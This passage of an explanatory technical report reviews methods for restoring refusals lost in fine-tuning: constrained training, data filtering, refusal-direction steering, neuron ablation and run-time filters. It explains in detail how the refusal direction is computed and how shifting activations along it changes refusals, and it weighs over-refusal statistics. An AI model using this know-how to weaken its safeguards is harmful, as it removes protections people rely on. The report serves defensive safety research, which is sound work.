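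Yi and colleagues compared mixing, Lisa and SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B. They trained it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Each defence had 100 safety examples, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | Flagged rate, 5% harmful data | Flagged rate, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
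| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| Refusal mixing | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad's advantage over mixing appears only as the share of harmful examples rises. At 5%, the two methods perform equally well. Based on these results, a clinic with clean consultations has little reason to prefer SafeGrad, while a company that trains on whatever its customers upload has a much better reason to use it.

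### SafeGrad against mixing on harmless data

*Lost in Refusal* is the more relevant test for accidental drift because its training data was harmless. The team ran SafeGrad through SafeTune and compared it with mixing in one or five copies of the 47 refusals. The table averages the comparison's two seeds. The over-refusal columns show the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

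| Version of Tiny Aya | Korean flagged rate | English over-refusal | Korean over-refusal | Task score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 6.32 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.87 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.87 |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 5.90 |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.88 |

In Korean, SafeGrad's flagged rate was 8.4 points lower than plain fine-tuning's (95% interval 5.5 to 11.3, over all three seeds), which matched a prediction in the team's preregistration. The rate was still 4.4 points above the reference model's, so SafeGrad prevented about two thirds of the measured rise. Some of the remaining rise may be judge error, since the flagged rate on harmless Korean prompts also rose by 3.3 points under SafeGrad.

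Compared with SafeGrad, five copies of the refusals lowered the rate of flagged Korean answers by a further 2.7 points (about eight fewer out of 291) and raised English over-refusal by 5.2 points (13 more refusals out of 250 harmless questions). A single copy did about as well as SafeGrad in Korean but caused nearly all of the extra over-refusal.

The amount of safety training doesn't explain the difference, because the model was trained on a refusal 705 times with five copies and about 684 times with SafeGrad. The loss may explain it better. SafeGrad's KL loss is lowest when the model is exactly as likely to refuse as the reference model, and its over-refusal rate ended close to the reference model's. Ordinary training on refusals has no such stopping point, so it keeps making them more probable. Adding harmless questions that sound alarming, paired with good answers, might help, but the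 team didn't try it.

The case for five copies over SafeGrad is weak. The interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from 0.5 to 5.2, the comparison was exploratory, and the team tried only one untuned configuration of each repair. Nobody has read the repaired models' answers, and if the judge responds to explicit refusal phrases, it would favour mixing, which trains the model to use them.

The refusals and the test prompts both came from the MultiJail benchmark. On 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, SafeGrad cut the Korean flagged rate by 7.2 points and five copies cut it by 8.5. Both repairs therefore work beyond MultiJail, but their results on XSTest differ by only 1.3 points.

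The results also varied by task and model. When the team trained Tiny Aya to summarise news, mixing in five copies lowered the Korean flagged rate by 5.6 points, while SafeGrad's 2.3-point reduction could have been due to chance. Compared with the reference model, over-refusal in English rose by 9.5 points with mixing and 4.8 with SafeGrad. On IBM's Granite model, SafeGrad lowered the Korean flagged rate from 40.3% to 15.1%, below the reference model's 19.2%. But it refused 22% to 25% of the harmless English prompts, against 9.6% for the original model and 11% to 17% after plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad's low over-refusal on Tiny Aya apparently does not hold for every model.

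### Methods that fail on other models and data

Most constrained methods did much worse than SafeGrad in SafeTune's trials. Seven barely beat undefended fine-tuning: LookAhead, TAR, Lisa, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP. Seth and colleagues also report that these methods didn't transfer between model families, with mean refusal rates of 22% or less.

That 22% probably describes one unusually hard case. Of the 16 drifted checkpoints, only the Llama-3.2-3B trained on code has a mean refusal rate below 22%, at 13.6%. The seven methods may do better where the drift is milder, but they are nearly all of the constrained methods whose results the paper reports by name.

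*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that using a defence can be worse than using no defence. The models were fine-tuned on harmless medical and financial data, and their attack success rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

| Defence | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC, which protects weights that mattered earlier | 9.5% | 78.5% |
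| RepNoise, which scrambles representations of harmful content | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The figures move in half-point steps, so each is probably based on about 200 prompts. If so, differences from the undefended model of less than about 7 or 8 points could be due to chance. All of the EWC differences are that small, as are probably most of those for SAP and RepNoise. Vaccine's differences are much larger.

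The paper's explanation is that the disturbance Vaccine adds follows the gradient of the task loss, so without harmful examples in the data it pushes the model toward harmful behaviour instead of away from it. The paper also found that fine-tuning barely changed the structure of the models' internal representations, with an average similarity above 0.988 on a scale where 1 means identical. The damage seems to arise mostly at the output. If that is right, Vaccine protects a part of the model that fine-tuning barely changes.

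These failures are evidence against running Vaccine on the user's data, but they don't show that it fails in its intended use, on safety data before the fine-tune.

SAP's failure is more surprising, because *Antibody* describes it as a method for harmless data. SAP uses a probe, a small detector trained on the model's activations, to steer updates away from harmful directions. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, the probe was trained on harmful examples and never activates on harmless ones, so its corrections point in arbitrary directions. A developer can check for this by logging how often a defence's safety term is active.

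The paper's own method also searches for a worst-case disturbance, but for the one that moves the model's output probabilities furthest from those of a frozen reference model. That target makes sense with harmless data because it doesn't depend on the task loss. But many of the defences above also did well in their inventors' tests, so this one needs independent testing.

### Which method produced SafeTune's best result

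SafeTune's paper attributes the 93.6% mean refusal rate on legal data, among other results, to "SafeGrad/Vaccine". On the matching task tests, the models also scored 8.9 points higher in maths and 10.1 points higher in law than after plain fine-tuning.

The method was almost certainly SafeGrad, because the results table includes it but not Vaccine. The joint name also appears in the paper's overview of methods with two separate citations, so it seems to label two related entries rather than a combined method. The sample code has a separate trainer for Vaccine, and the ICML results suggest that Vaccine is unlikely to have produced such a high refusal rate. The paper never states which trainer ran, so this evidence isn't proof, but SafeGrad is the better starting point for anyone repeating the experiment.

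### Choosing the training data

A developer can also keep the training method and change the training data. *SAFE-DRIFT* selects a subset of the training pool that should improve performance on the task without changing another behaviour the developer wants to keep. The developer supplies prompts that represent this behaviour.

For a small weight change Δ, the drift on those prompts is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly a move in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. If g is the gradient of the task loss, the best change within a limit on drift and a limit on size is proportional to

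−(F + αI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and α depends on the two limits. As in Bach and colleagues' repair, the inverse shrinks the change in the costly directions, and here α limits how uneven the shrinking can be. With a gradient of (1, 1), costs of 25 and 1 on the diagonal of F, and α = 1, the second weight moves 13 times as far as the first instead of 25 times. The method then picks examples whose combined gradient comes closest to this ideal change.

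In the medical experiment, the method chose 500 exam questions from a pool of 2,000. The table gives the change in percentage points after fine-tuning. LESS is an earlier method that picks the examples most useful for the task.

| Selection | Medical exam (MedQA) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Social bias test (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

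SAFE-DRIFT nearly halved the loss of truthfulness compared with random selection, but it gave up more than half of the gain on the medical task. The paper attributes this to entanglement, since 77% of the candidate questions improved the task partly through directions that also affect the protected behaviour. That leaves too few examples without side effects for selection to avoid the trade-off.

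The coding result looks better but is less certain. Python ability improved about as much as with random selection, and the stereotype score rose by 0.15 instead of 0.54, but both figures varied by more than 0.5 between seeds. Models trained this way also learned more of the coding task and drifted less than models trained with replay, which mixes in examples of the protected behaviour as 10% or 20% of the training data, much as refusal mixing does.

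*SAFE-DRIFT* reports no refusal rates, so it is unknown whether its method helps preserve refusals. A developer could try using harmful prompts as the protected set, since the method needs only prompts and samples the answers from the original model. Any benefit may be modest, since Guo and colleagues reduced the drift but didn't prevent it when they selected the examples that conflicted least with safety.

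### Tracing lost refusals to particular examples

Sometimes the data contains examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found such examples in Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models. Ai2, the research institute that publishes both Dolci and Olmo, described the work in September 2026. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) improved the model's general ability but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those presented as fictional or hypothetical.

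Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the paper *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), explains how the company traced the cause. Before training, researchers run the data through a model whose internal concepts they can interpret. They check which concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, since training should strengthen those. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9).

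Part of the safety loss came from pairs in which the preferred answer played along with a harmful fictional scenario and the rejected answer refused. After Goodfire corrected for these pairs, DPO gave a similar gain in ability without the loss of safety. To test the method on a problem with a known cause, the team added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the planted data and removed the effect. It only partly fixed two other problems, invented web links and flattery in reply to nonsense physics. Goodfire sells a product based on these techniques, so independent tests matter.

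*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo model on 25,000 examples, scored each example for its likely contribution to a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% most linked to that habit didn't reduce it.

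Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples linked to refusal reduced it, and models trained only on code or reasoning problems didn't learn to refuse at all. Adding the removed examples to a code-only run restored refusal. Refusal seems to depend on particular examples more than most habits do, which may be why mixing in a few dozen refusals has such a large effect.

A loss of refusals may not always have a traceable cause. Dolci contained answers that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, but Alpaca and the clinic's consultations may contain none, in which case there are no bad examples to remove.

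The clinic's old advice is a better target for filtering. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, and it misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. Removing a random half of the data lowered this only to 13.9%. When a language model read every example and chose which half to remove, it caught 97% of the bad advice, and the misbehaviour fell to zero. This worked better than the more technical methods, including one that took about two hours on eight high-end GPUs. The clinic could filter its archive the same way before training again, but it would need to run the language model on its own computers because the consultations name patients.

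## Correcting the model while it runs

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still correct its behaviour while it runs, and SafeTune's intervention guide recommends steering and run-time filters for this. Steering changes the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, so the developer has to run the model on their own servers. A customer who reaches the model only through a provider's interface can usually filter only its inputs and outputs.

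### Activations and the refusal direction

For each token, a model holds a list of numbers called an activation, and every layer adds to these numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The weights stay the same for every prompt, but the activations differ. The model computes next-token probabilities from the last layer's activation.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 chat models depended on a single direction in these activations. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

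r = average harmful activation − average harmless activation

They computed a candidate for every layer and kept the one that worked best on another 32 prompts of each kind. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind and divides the resulting vector by its length to keep only its direction.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of any activation with this vector measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction. It is 7.8 for the harmful average and 2.8 for the harmless average.

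### Adding the direction back

To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of r to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αr

Suppose a drifted model refuses whenever an activation scores above 6, and its activation for a harmful request is (3, 3), which scores 4.2.

| Strength α | Score of the harmful request | Score of an average harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
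| 1 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

At α = 0.5 the model refuses only the harmful request, and at α = 1 it refuses both. Steering raises every score by the same amount, so it doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests any better at that layer. It has much the same effect as lowering the score at which the model refuses. In real data, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so a strength that restores most refusals will usually add some needless ones.

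When Arditi and colleagues added the full direction, the models refused even harmless instructions. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*Lost in Refusal* tested this on the fine-tuned Tiny Aya in an exploratory diagnostic with 80 Korean prompts. Adding the direction back cut the share of flagged answers from 21.2% (17 answers) to 1.2% (one answer). It also brought over-refusal to 25%, compared with about 15% in English for the model trained on five copies of its own refusals. The team concludes that the intervention is not specific. A lower strength might have worked better, since 1.2% is well below the reference model's 5.2%.

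The same strength value can have different effects in different libraries. In the example above, α = 1 moves the activation by 5 if the library uses r itself, but by only 1 if it first scales r to length 1. SafeTune's sample code for contrastive activation addition, a similar method, uses a multiplier of 20. A developer should check the vector's length before copying that number.

The layer at which a correction is applied also matters. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that the signal for "this request is harmful" was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal grew through the late layers. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were almost at right angles (a cosine of at most 0.10). The effect of adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, faded before it reached the output. Recognising harm and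 producing a refusal therefore seem to be separate steps, and strengthening the model's recognition of harm may not restore its refusals.

Refusal may have several parts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT into components. Strengthening one on ordinary prompts produced language about unsafe content, and strengthening another produced "meta-style deflection". A phrase matcher could easily score these two kinds of answer differently, so a developer should read some of a steered model's answers before trusting its refusal rate.

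### Steering only when a test fires

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a test that decides whether to steer at all. Their method, CAST, needs a second vector c, the condition vector, which they estimate from harmful and harmless prompts. It works as follows:

1. While the model reads the prompt, compare its activation h at one layer with c.
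2. Compute |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), the size of the cosine similarity between them. (The published formula compares h with its projection onto c, which comes to the same thing. The code also applies a smoothing function.)
3. If the result passes a threshold, add the refusal vector at the chosen later layers. Otherwise leave the model alone.

With c = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.7, an activation of (4, 3) scores 0.8 and triggers steering, while (3, 4) scores 0.6 and doesn't. In some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the developer may have to trigger steering when the score is below the threshold instead.

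Lee and colleagues derived their condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and an equal number of harmless ones. They then searched over layers and thresholds to find the best setting. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented the method, limited this search to the first 15 layers and chose the setting that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts.

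In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, ordinary steering made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With conditional steering, the model answered, but the first item on its list was the European Union, which is not a country.

CAST's over-refusal depends mostly on how often its test triggers by mistake. *PatchBench* (2026) gives CAST and ordinary steering the same refusal vector at the same strength, so any difference in the results must come from the test. CAST's official code runs the test only while the model processes the prompt, so it would probably miss a harmful answer, such as an unsafe dose, to an innocent question.

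The test may also work less well in some languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the average harmful and harmless activations were 37.4 units apart in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages tested. A clinic that set its threshold on English prompts should check how often the test fires in Hindi.

### Tracking the direction during training

*Safety Compass* (Imran and Aaliyan, 2025) presents a toolkit that estimates the refusal direction before fine-tuning and again about every 50 steps, then reports the cosine between the old and new directions. In the documentation, a cosine below 0.95 counts as meaningful drift.

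They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on three harmless datasets. The table shows the lowest cosine during training and the final one.

| Training data | Refusal | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.353, 0.378 | 0.687, 0.689 | 0.985, 0.985 |
| Dolly | 0.369, 0.439 | 0.644, 0.662 | 0.963, 0.967 |
| Code Alpaca | 0.338, 0.352 | 0.762, 0.786 | 0.996, 0.997 |

The refusal direction measurement fell to about 0.35 within 50 steps, and the model trained on Alpaca refused 25% fewer harmful requests. This makes the toolkit a promising early warning tool, since it needs only about 60 prompt pairs and no judge.

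Imran and Aaliyan conclude that refusal is the most fragile of the three behaviours, but it might look more fragile because of where and how they measured it. They measured refusal at layer 31 and sycophancy at layer 18, and they estimated the refusal direction by changing the user's question but the other two by changing the system prompt. Behaviour related to deception also changed modestly although its direction hardly moved, so a stable cosine doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

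*Safety Compass* also measures how well the old direction and a new one each separate harmful from harmless requests, because a model may still distinguish them after the direction rotates. If the new direction separates them and the old one doesn't, the model still encodes the distinction, but along a different direction.

This also affects steering. With a cosine of 0.35 between the old and new directions, a push along the old one moves the activation only 35% as far along the new one. A developer should estimate the direction in both the reference model and the drifted model, and test both estimates.

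Tracking can also miss differences between languages. In *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuning moved Korean and English prompts almost equally far along the reference model's refusal direction (about 3.5 units, differing by 0.08). This movement therefore can't explain why the flagged rate rose so much more in Korean.

### Finding the neurons and circuits behind refusal

Other diagnosis tools search for the particular parts of the model that produce refusal. SafeTune's tools flagged roughly 450 candidate safety neurons in the clinical assistant, where a neuron is one row of a weight matrix and produces one number in a layer's output. The tools can also trace circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour, down to individual attention heads, which relate tokens to one another.

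A list of the model parts thought to cause a behaviour is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The usual test is ablation: switching off the listed parts and checking whether the behaviour changes. A good test also switches off an equal number of randomly chosen parts for comparison, because almost any damage can change how a model answers.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied this test to several methods for choosing neurons. The study, like SafeTune, comes from Lexsi Labs. The researchers looked for neurons that push a model to comply with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones. If a method has found the right neurons, setting their weights to zero should make the model refuse more.

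The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation. The random neurons came from the same layers in the same numbers.

| Type of harmful request | Neurons switched off | Refusals, chosen neurons | Refusals, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
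| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters, not just the choice of layers. But the effect on the original model is smaller than it appears in the table. The model refused 48.8% of the hateful requests before any change, so the chosen neurons raised that rate by about 33 points and the random ones lowered it by 21. For medical and legal requests, switching off so many neurons damaged the model so badly that its score on school maths fell to zero.

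The more selective edits had side effects too. For hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless prompts sound alarming, rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Maths accuracy fell by 22 to 34 points. Eswar and colleagues label the edited models unfit for deployment.

Developers should be cautious about any list of "safety neurons", because a list can be repeatable and still wrong. Ranking neurons by their average activity gave almost the same order from 8 text samples as from 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994), but switching off the neurons chosen this way lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

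Second, two good methods can identify almost entirely different neurons. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients both found neurons that increased refusal, but only 3% to 6% of the neurons found by either method were found by both. Many different sets of neurons can therefore affect refusal, and finding one set doesn't show that refusal depends on it alone.

A neuron can also affect more than one behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) looked for the neurons behind a model's remarks that it might be taking a test. Intervening on those neurons also reduced refusals, even on questions where the model made no such remarks.

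The software can also be at fault. The *Lost in Refusal* team reported that in CircuitKIT, the circuit-finding tool, scores depend on the batch size and a check scores a different circuit from the one the tool found. They also reported that its random comparison circuit is usually empty, which would make almost any circuit look important by comparison.

In practice, diagnosis only suggests where to try a repair first. In the finance case, steering worked better in the early layers than in the later ones the diagnosis had identified.

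### The credit-risk model

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. They then tested it with adversarial prompts about fair lending. The model refused none of them, and in 95.8% of its responses it gave reasons based on protected characteristics such as sex or religion, which is labeled a "bias leak" in the table.

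The repair had two stages: a weight patch, then gentle steering in the early layers.

| Version | General refusals | Fair-lending refusals | Bias leak | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Drifted | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Weight patch | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Weight patch and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Steering returned fair-lending refusals to 8.3%, but the bias leak stayed well above the reference model's 66.7%. Seth and colleagues' statement that steering "closed the residual gap" is therefore true only of the refusals.

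The fair-lending figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests the test used 24 prompts. If so, refusals went from two to none, then to one, then back to two, and any of those changes could be due to chance. The bias leak rose from 16 answers to 23 after fine-tuning. In a paired test on the same prompts, that rise would have a p-value below 0.04, so it is probably real. The later fall from 23 to 20 would have a p-value of at least 0.25, so there is no good evidence that the repair reduced bias.

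The repaired model is unfit for lending, and a larger test would not change that. The reference model was itself unfit, since it refused only one in twelve of these prompts and gave biased reasons in two thirds of its responses. Even a repair that fully restored the reference model's behavior would leave a lender with a model it shouldn't use. The repaired model is more biased than the reference model, and no improvement in general refusals makes up for that.

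Steering the model toward refusal may also be unsuitable here. A loan officer with an ordinary application needs a decision based on income and debts, so a refusal to answer doesn't help. The lender should set its own limit on biased reasons and work toward it, probably starting with the reasons given in its training data.

### Run-time filters

A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it considers unsafe. SafeTune can also route requests according to a policy. Most filters work only on text, so fine-tuning the main model can't damage them. But they can take a lot of computing power to run. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, four times as many as the clinic's assistant.

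Many filters are the same classifiers that serve as judges in an audit, and they make the same mistakes. People can correct for wrong flags after an audit, but a filter blocks each answer it wrongly flags. As an output filter, Qwen3Guard would have blocked 11.1% of the fine-tuned Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmless prompts. A developer should also not use the same classifier as both filter and judge, because the filter would already have removed any answer the judge would flag.

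### HyperSafe

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) argue that a general filter may miss problems specific to one fine-tuned model. They instead use a small side network that reads the model's activations and scores each prompt from 0 to 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest.

Training a new side network for every fine-tune would be slow, so another network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. The developer runs 50 prompts from the model's field through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork uses these averages to produce the side network in under a minute. The side network makes the model 3% to 4% larger.

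Aliev and colleagues trained hypernetworks on 18 fine-tunes at a time and tested them on four others, for a total of 12 test fine-tunes for each of two models. Each cell shows the averages for the reference model, the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned model with HyperSafe, in that order.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0% → 22.4% → 0.1% | 3.6% → 19.2% → 0.1% |
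| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2% → 23.3% → 0.0% | 0.6% → 18.6% → 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0% → 22.2% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 30.8% → 0.1% |
| Task score | 47.7 → 69.3 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 73.0 → 72.8 |

These are the lowest rates of harmful answers of any repair covered so far, and task scores fall by less than one point on average. Llama's scores fall further on two tasks, from 94.1 to 90.6 on sorting news articles and from 37.8 to 34.4 on Dolly. The side network only decides whether to refuse, so the first drop probably means that it blocked at least 3.5% of ordinary news articles.

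The main gap in these tests is that they include no over-refusal benchmark. The safe prompts used to train the side networks all came from the fine-tuned model's own task, and the harmful ones came from BeaverTails. A side network could therefore do well by learning to recognise its task and refusing nearly everything else. The clinic would need to know whether the model would still answer the parent's question about paracetamol. Removing a part of the hypernetwork's training that used safe prompts cut Llama's average task score on four datasets from 61.6 to 48.9, so blocking safe prompts is a real risk.

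The comparison with Llama Guard 4 is encouraging. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of AdvBench prompts and 6.7% of HEx-PHI prompts, while HyperSafe missed almost none. Llama Guard 4 also missed 53.6% of BeaverTails prompts, but HyperSafe had trained on other prompts from that set. This comparison also omits the rate at which each system blocks harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether HyperSafe is more accurate or only stricter.

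The amount of work also depends on whether the developer already has a hypernetwork for their base model. With one, they can protect a new fine-tune almost immediately. The clinic uses Llama-3.2-3B, which Aliev and colleagues did not test, so it would first have to fine-tune that model on many datasets and train a side network for each one.

### When the wrapper is missing

A server that loads only a model's weights runs it without steering, filters or side networks. The Llama model fine-tuned on the OpenHermes instruction dataset gave harmful answers to 85.6% of AdvBench's prompts without HyperSafe and to none with it. In the finance case, the server would keep the weight patch but lose the gains from steering, and general refusals would fall from 97.5% to 93.5%.

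A developer may not notice that the steering has been lost, because the model still loads normally and does its usual work just as well, or slightly better. The loss could follow a routine change, such as a move to faster serving software that doesn't run the steering code. It helps that SafeTune can run a steered model on three serving systems, but the developer still has to set up the wrapper on each one.

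A developer can guard against this by running the safety tests on the live service instead of on the saved checkpoint. Each time the server starts, it can also send itself a few harmful prompts that only the protected model refuses, and stay offline if the model complies with any of them. Neither check helps with a copy of the weights that someone else runs, so a company that plans to publish its model or give it to customers needs a repair in the weights.

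## Choosing, tuning and accepting a repair

A script can try several repairs on a drifted checkpoint at several strengths, run the same tests on each result and reject any that miss a set limit. People still have to decide which tests matter, set the limits, write the examples of harm that unlearning needs, and judge whether a doctor would trust an answer.

The limits a company sets can alone determine which repair it chooses. In *Lost in Refusal*, mixing in five copies of Tiny Aya's own refusals lowered the Korean flagged rate more than SafeGrad did but caused more over-refusal in English. A company that capped the increase in flagged answers at 2 points over the reference model would choose mixing, while one that capped the increase in over-refusal at 2 points would choose SafeGrad.

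It helps to separate the search for a repair from the decision to accept one. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) does this for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. Its guarantees hold however the system generates a change, provided that the acceptance rule uses data not used in the search. Likewise, a developer can automate the search as crudely as they want if the final test is strict.

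### SafeTune's guide as a decision procedure

SafeTune's intervention guide is documentation and not a function in the library, so the developer works through it by hand:

1. If you control the training run and still have the data, start with constrained fine-tuning.
2. If the weights are locked, use steering and run-time filters.
3. If you can edit the weights and have compatible reference models, start with a weight patch.
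4. If the patch doesn't meet your criteria, try Safe LoRA or unlearning with NPO.
5. Score every candidate with the same tests of refusal and capability.

The compatible models are the two from which SafeTune computes its safety vector. A developer who lacks them can still consider unlearning or steering.

The guide also covers how much compute each repair needs, and a patch needs the least. Patching takes under a minute, not counting the DPO run that produces the safety-trained copy, although Seth and colleagues plan to release some of these copies.

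The Lisbon clinic from earlier controls its training and has its consultation data, so if it followed the guide it would go straight to constrained fine-tuning. If it can get a safety-trained copy of its model, trying a patch first would also be reasonable, because a failed patch wastes little more than the time spent testing it.

Seth and colleagues based the guide only on drift they induced themselves, and they don't present it as a validated policy or a way to predict results. Its questions about access are still sound, because they follow from what each method needs to run. The order in which it recommends the methods is much less certain.

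### What the comparison of repair types supports

Seth and colleagues compare three repairs on four of their 16 drifted checkpoints. The table gives mean refusal rates and the labels they use for drift severity.

| Model and training data | Reference | Drifted | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths (mild) | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal (moderate) | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
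| Llama-3.1-8B, code (severe) | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code (severe) | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

All three repairs raised the refusal rate in every setting, but the table doesn't show which type of repair a developer should choose for a given amount of drift. The "moderate" legal checkpoint lost 28.4 points and the "severe" code checkpoint of the same model lost 29.2. This 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for two scores near 50%. NPO nevertheless ended 15.8 points higher on code than on legal data. Severity can't explain that gap, so the training data or NPO's settings probably do.

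The repairs' different starting points also distort the comparison. On Llama-3.2-3B, SafeGrad started from the reference model and finished 10.9 points above it, while NPO gained 85.5 points over the drifted checkpoint and task arithmetic gained 54.4.

Each figure also comes from a single run, and a repair's result can change with the seed. In *Lost in Refusal*, the same SafeGrad repair gave Korean flagged rates of 10.7%, 8.2% and 9.6% with three different seeds. A 3-point lead, such as task arithmetic's on maths, is therefore weak evidence that one repair is better. The choice among the best patches may matter even less, since the top three scored within 0.3 points of one another across eight pairs of models and datasets.

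A bigger problem is that nine of the 12 repaired scores are higher than the reference model's, and no over-refusal rates are reported with them. The maths checkpoint had lost only 2.8 points, and every repair raised its score to at least 13 points above the reference. A developer who could tolerate a 5-point loss might do better to leave that model unrepaired.

### Capability after repair

Capability scores would show some of the damage that a refusal rate does not, but only the first two rows of the table have complete scores. NPO's two highest refusal rates are in the other two rows.

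The available scores are encouraging. SafeGrad scored 8.9 points higher than the drifted checkpoint on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on MMLU's law questions, and Safe LoRA matched the gain in maths.

The repairs may have produced these gains by undoing damage from the fine-tune, without teaching the models anything new. A fine-tune can make a model worse at the task it was tuned for, as happened with Tiny Aya, and a repair that moved the model back toward the reference would then look like an improvement. Safe LoRA's result fits this explanation, because the method trims the fine-tune's changes without further training. The reference model's scores on the same tests would help settle the question.

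Seth and colleagues attribute SCRUB's score of zero on GSM8K to the method's lack of any protection for capability. The model may have lost its ability to do maths or stopped writing answers in a form the scorer could read. A developer should reject the repair in either case.

### Tuning on one set of prompts and testing on another

Most repairs have at least one setting, such as the strength of a patch. Task arithmetic ruined SafeTune's clinical assistant at full strength but helped it at a strength of 0.2, so the developer has to try several values to find a good one, a process called calibration.

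The best score in such a search is usually too high. Suppose a developer compares ten repair strengths on 200 prompts, and the true refusal rate is 80% at every strength. If the ten scores varied independently, the highest would average 84.4% by chance alone. In practice, the scores are correlated because all ten versions answer the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest would average about 83.1%. On new prompts, the chosen version would still average 80%.

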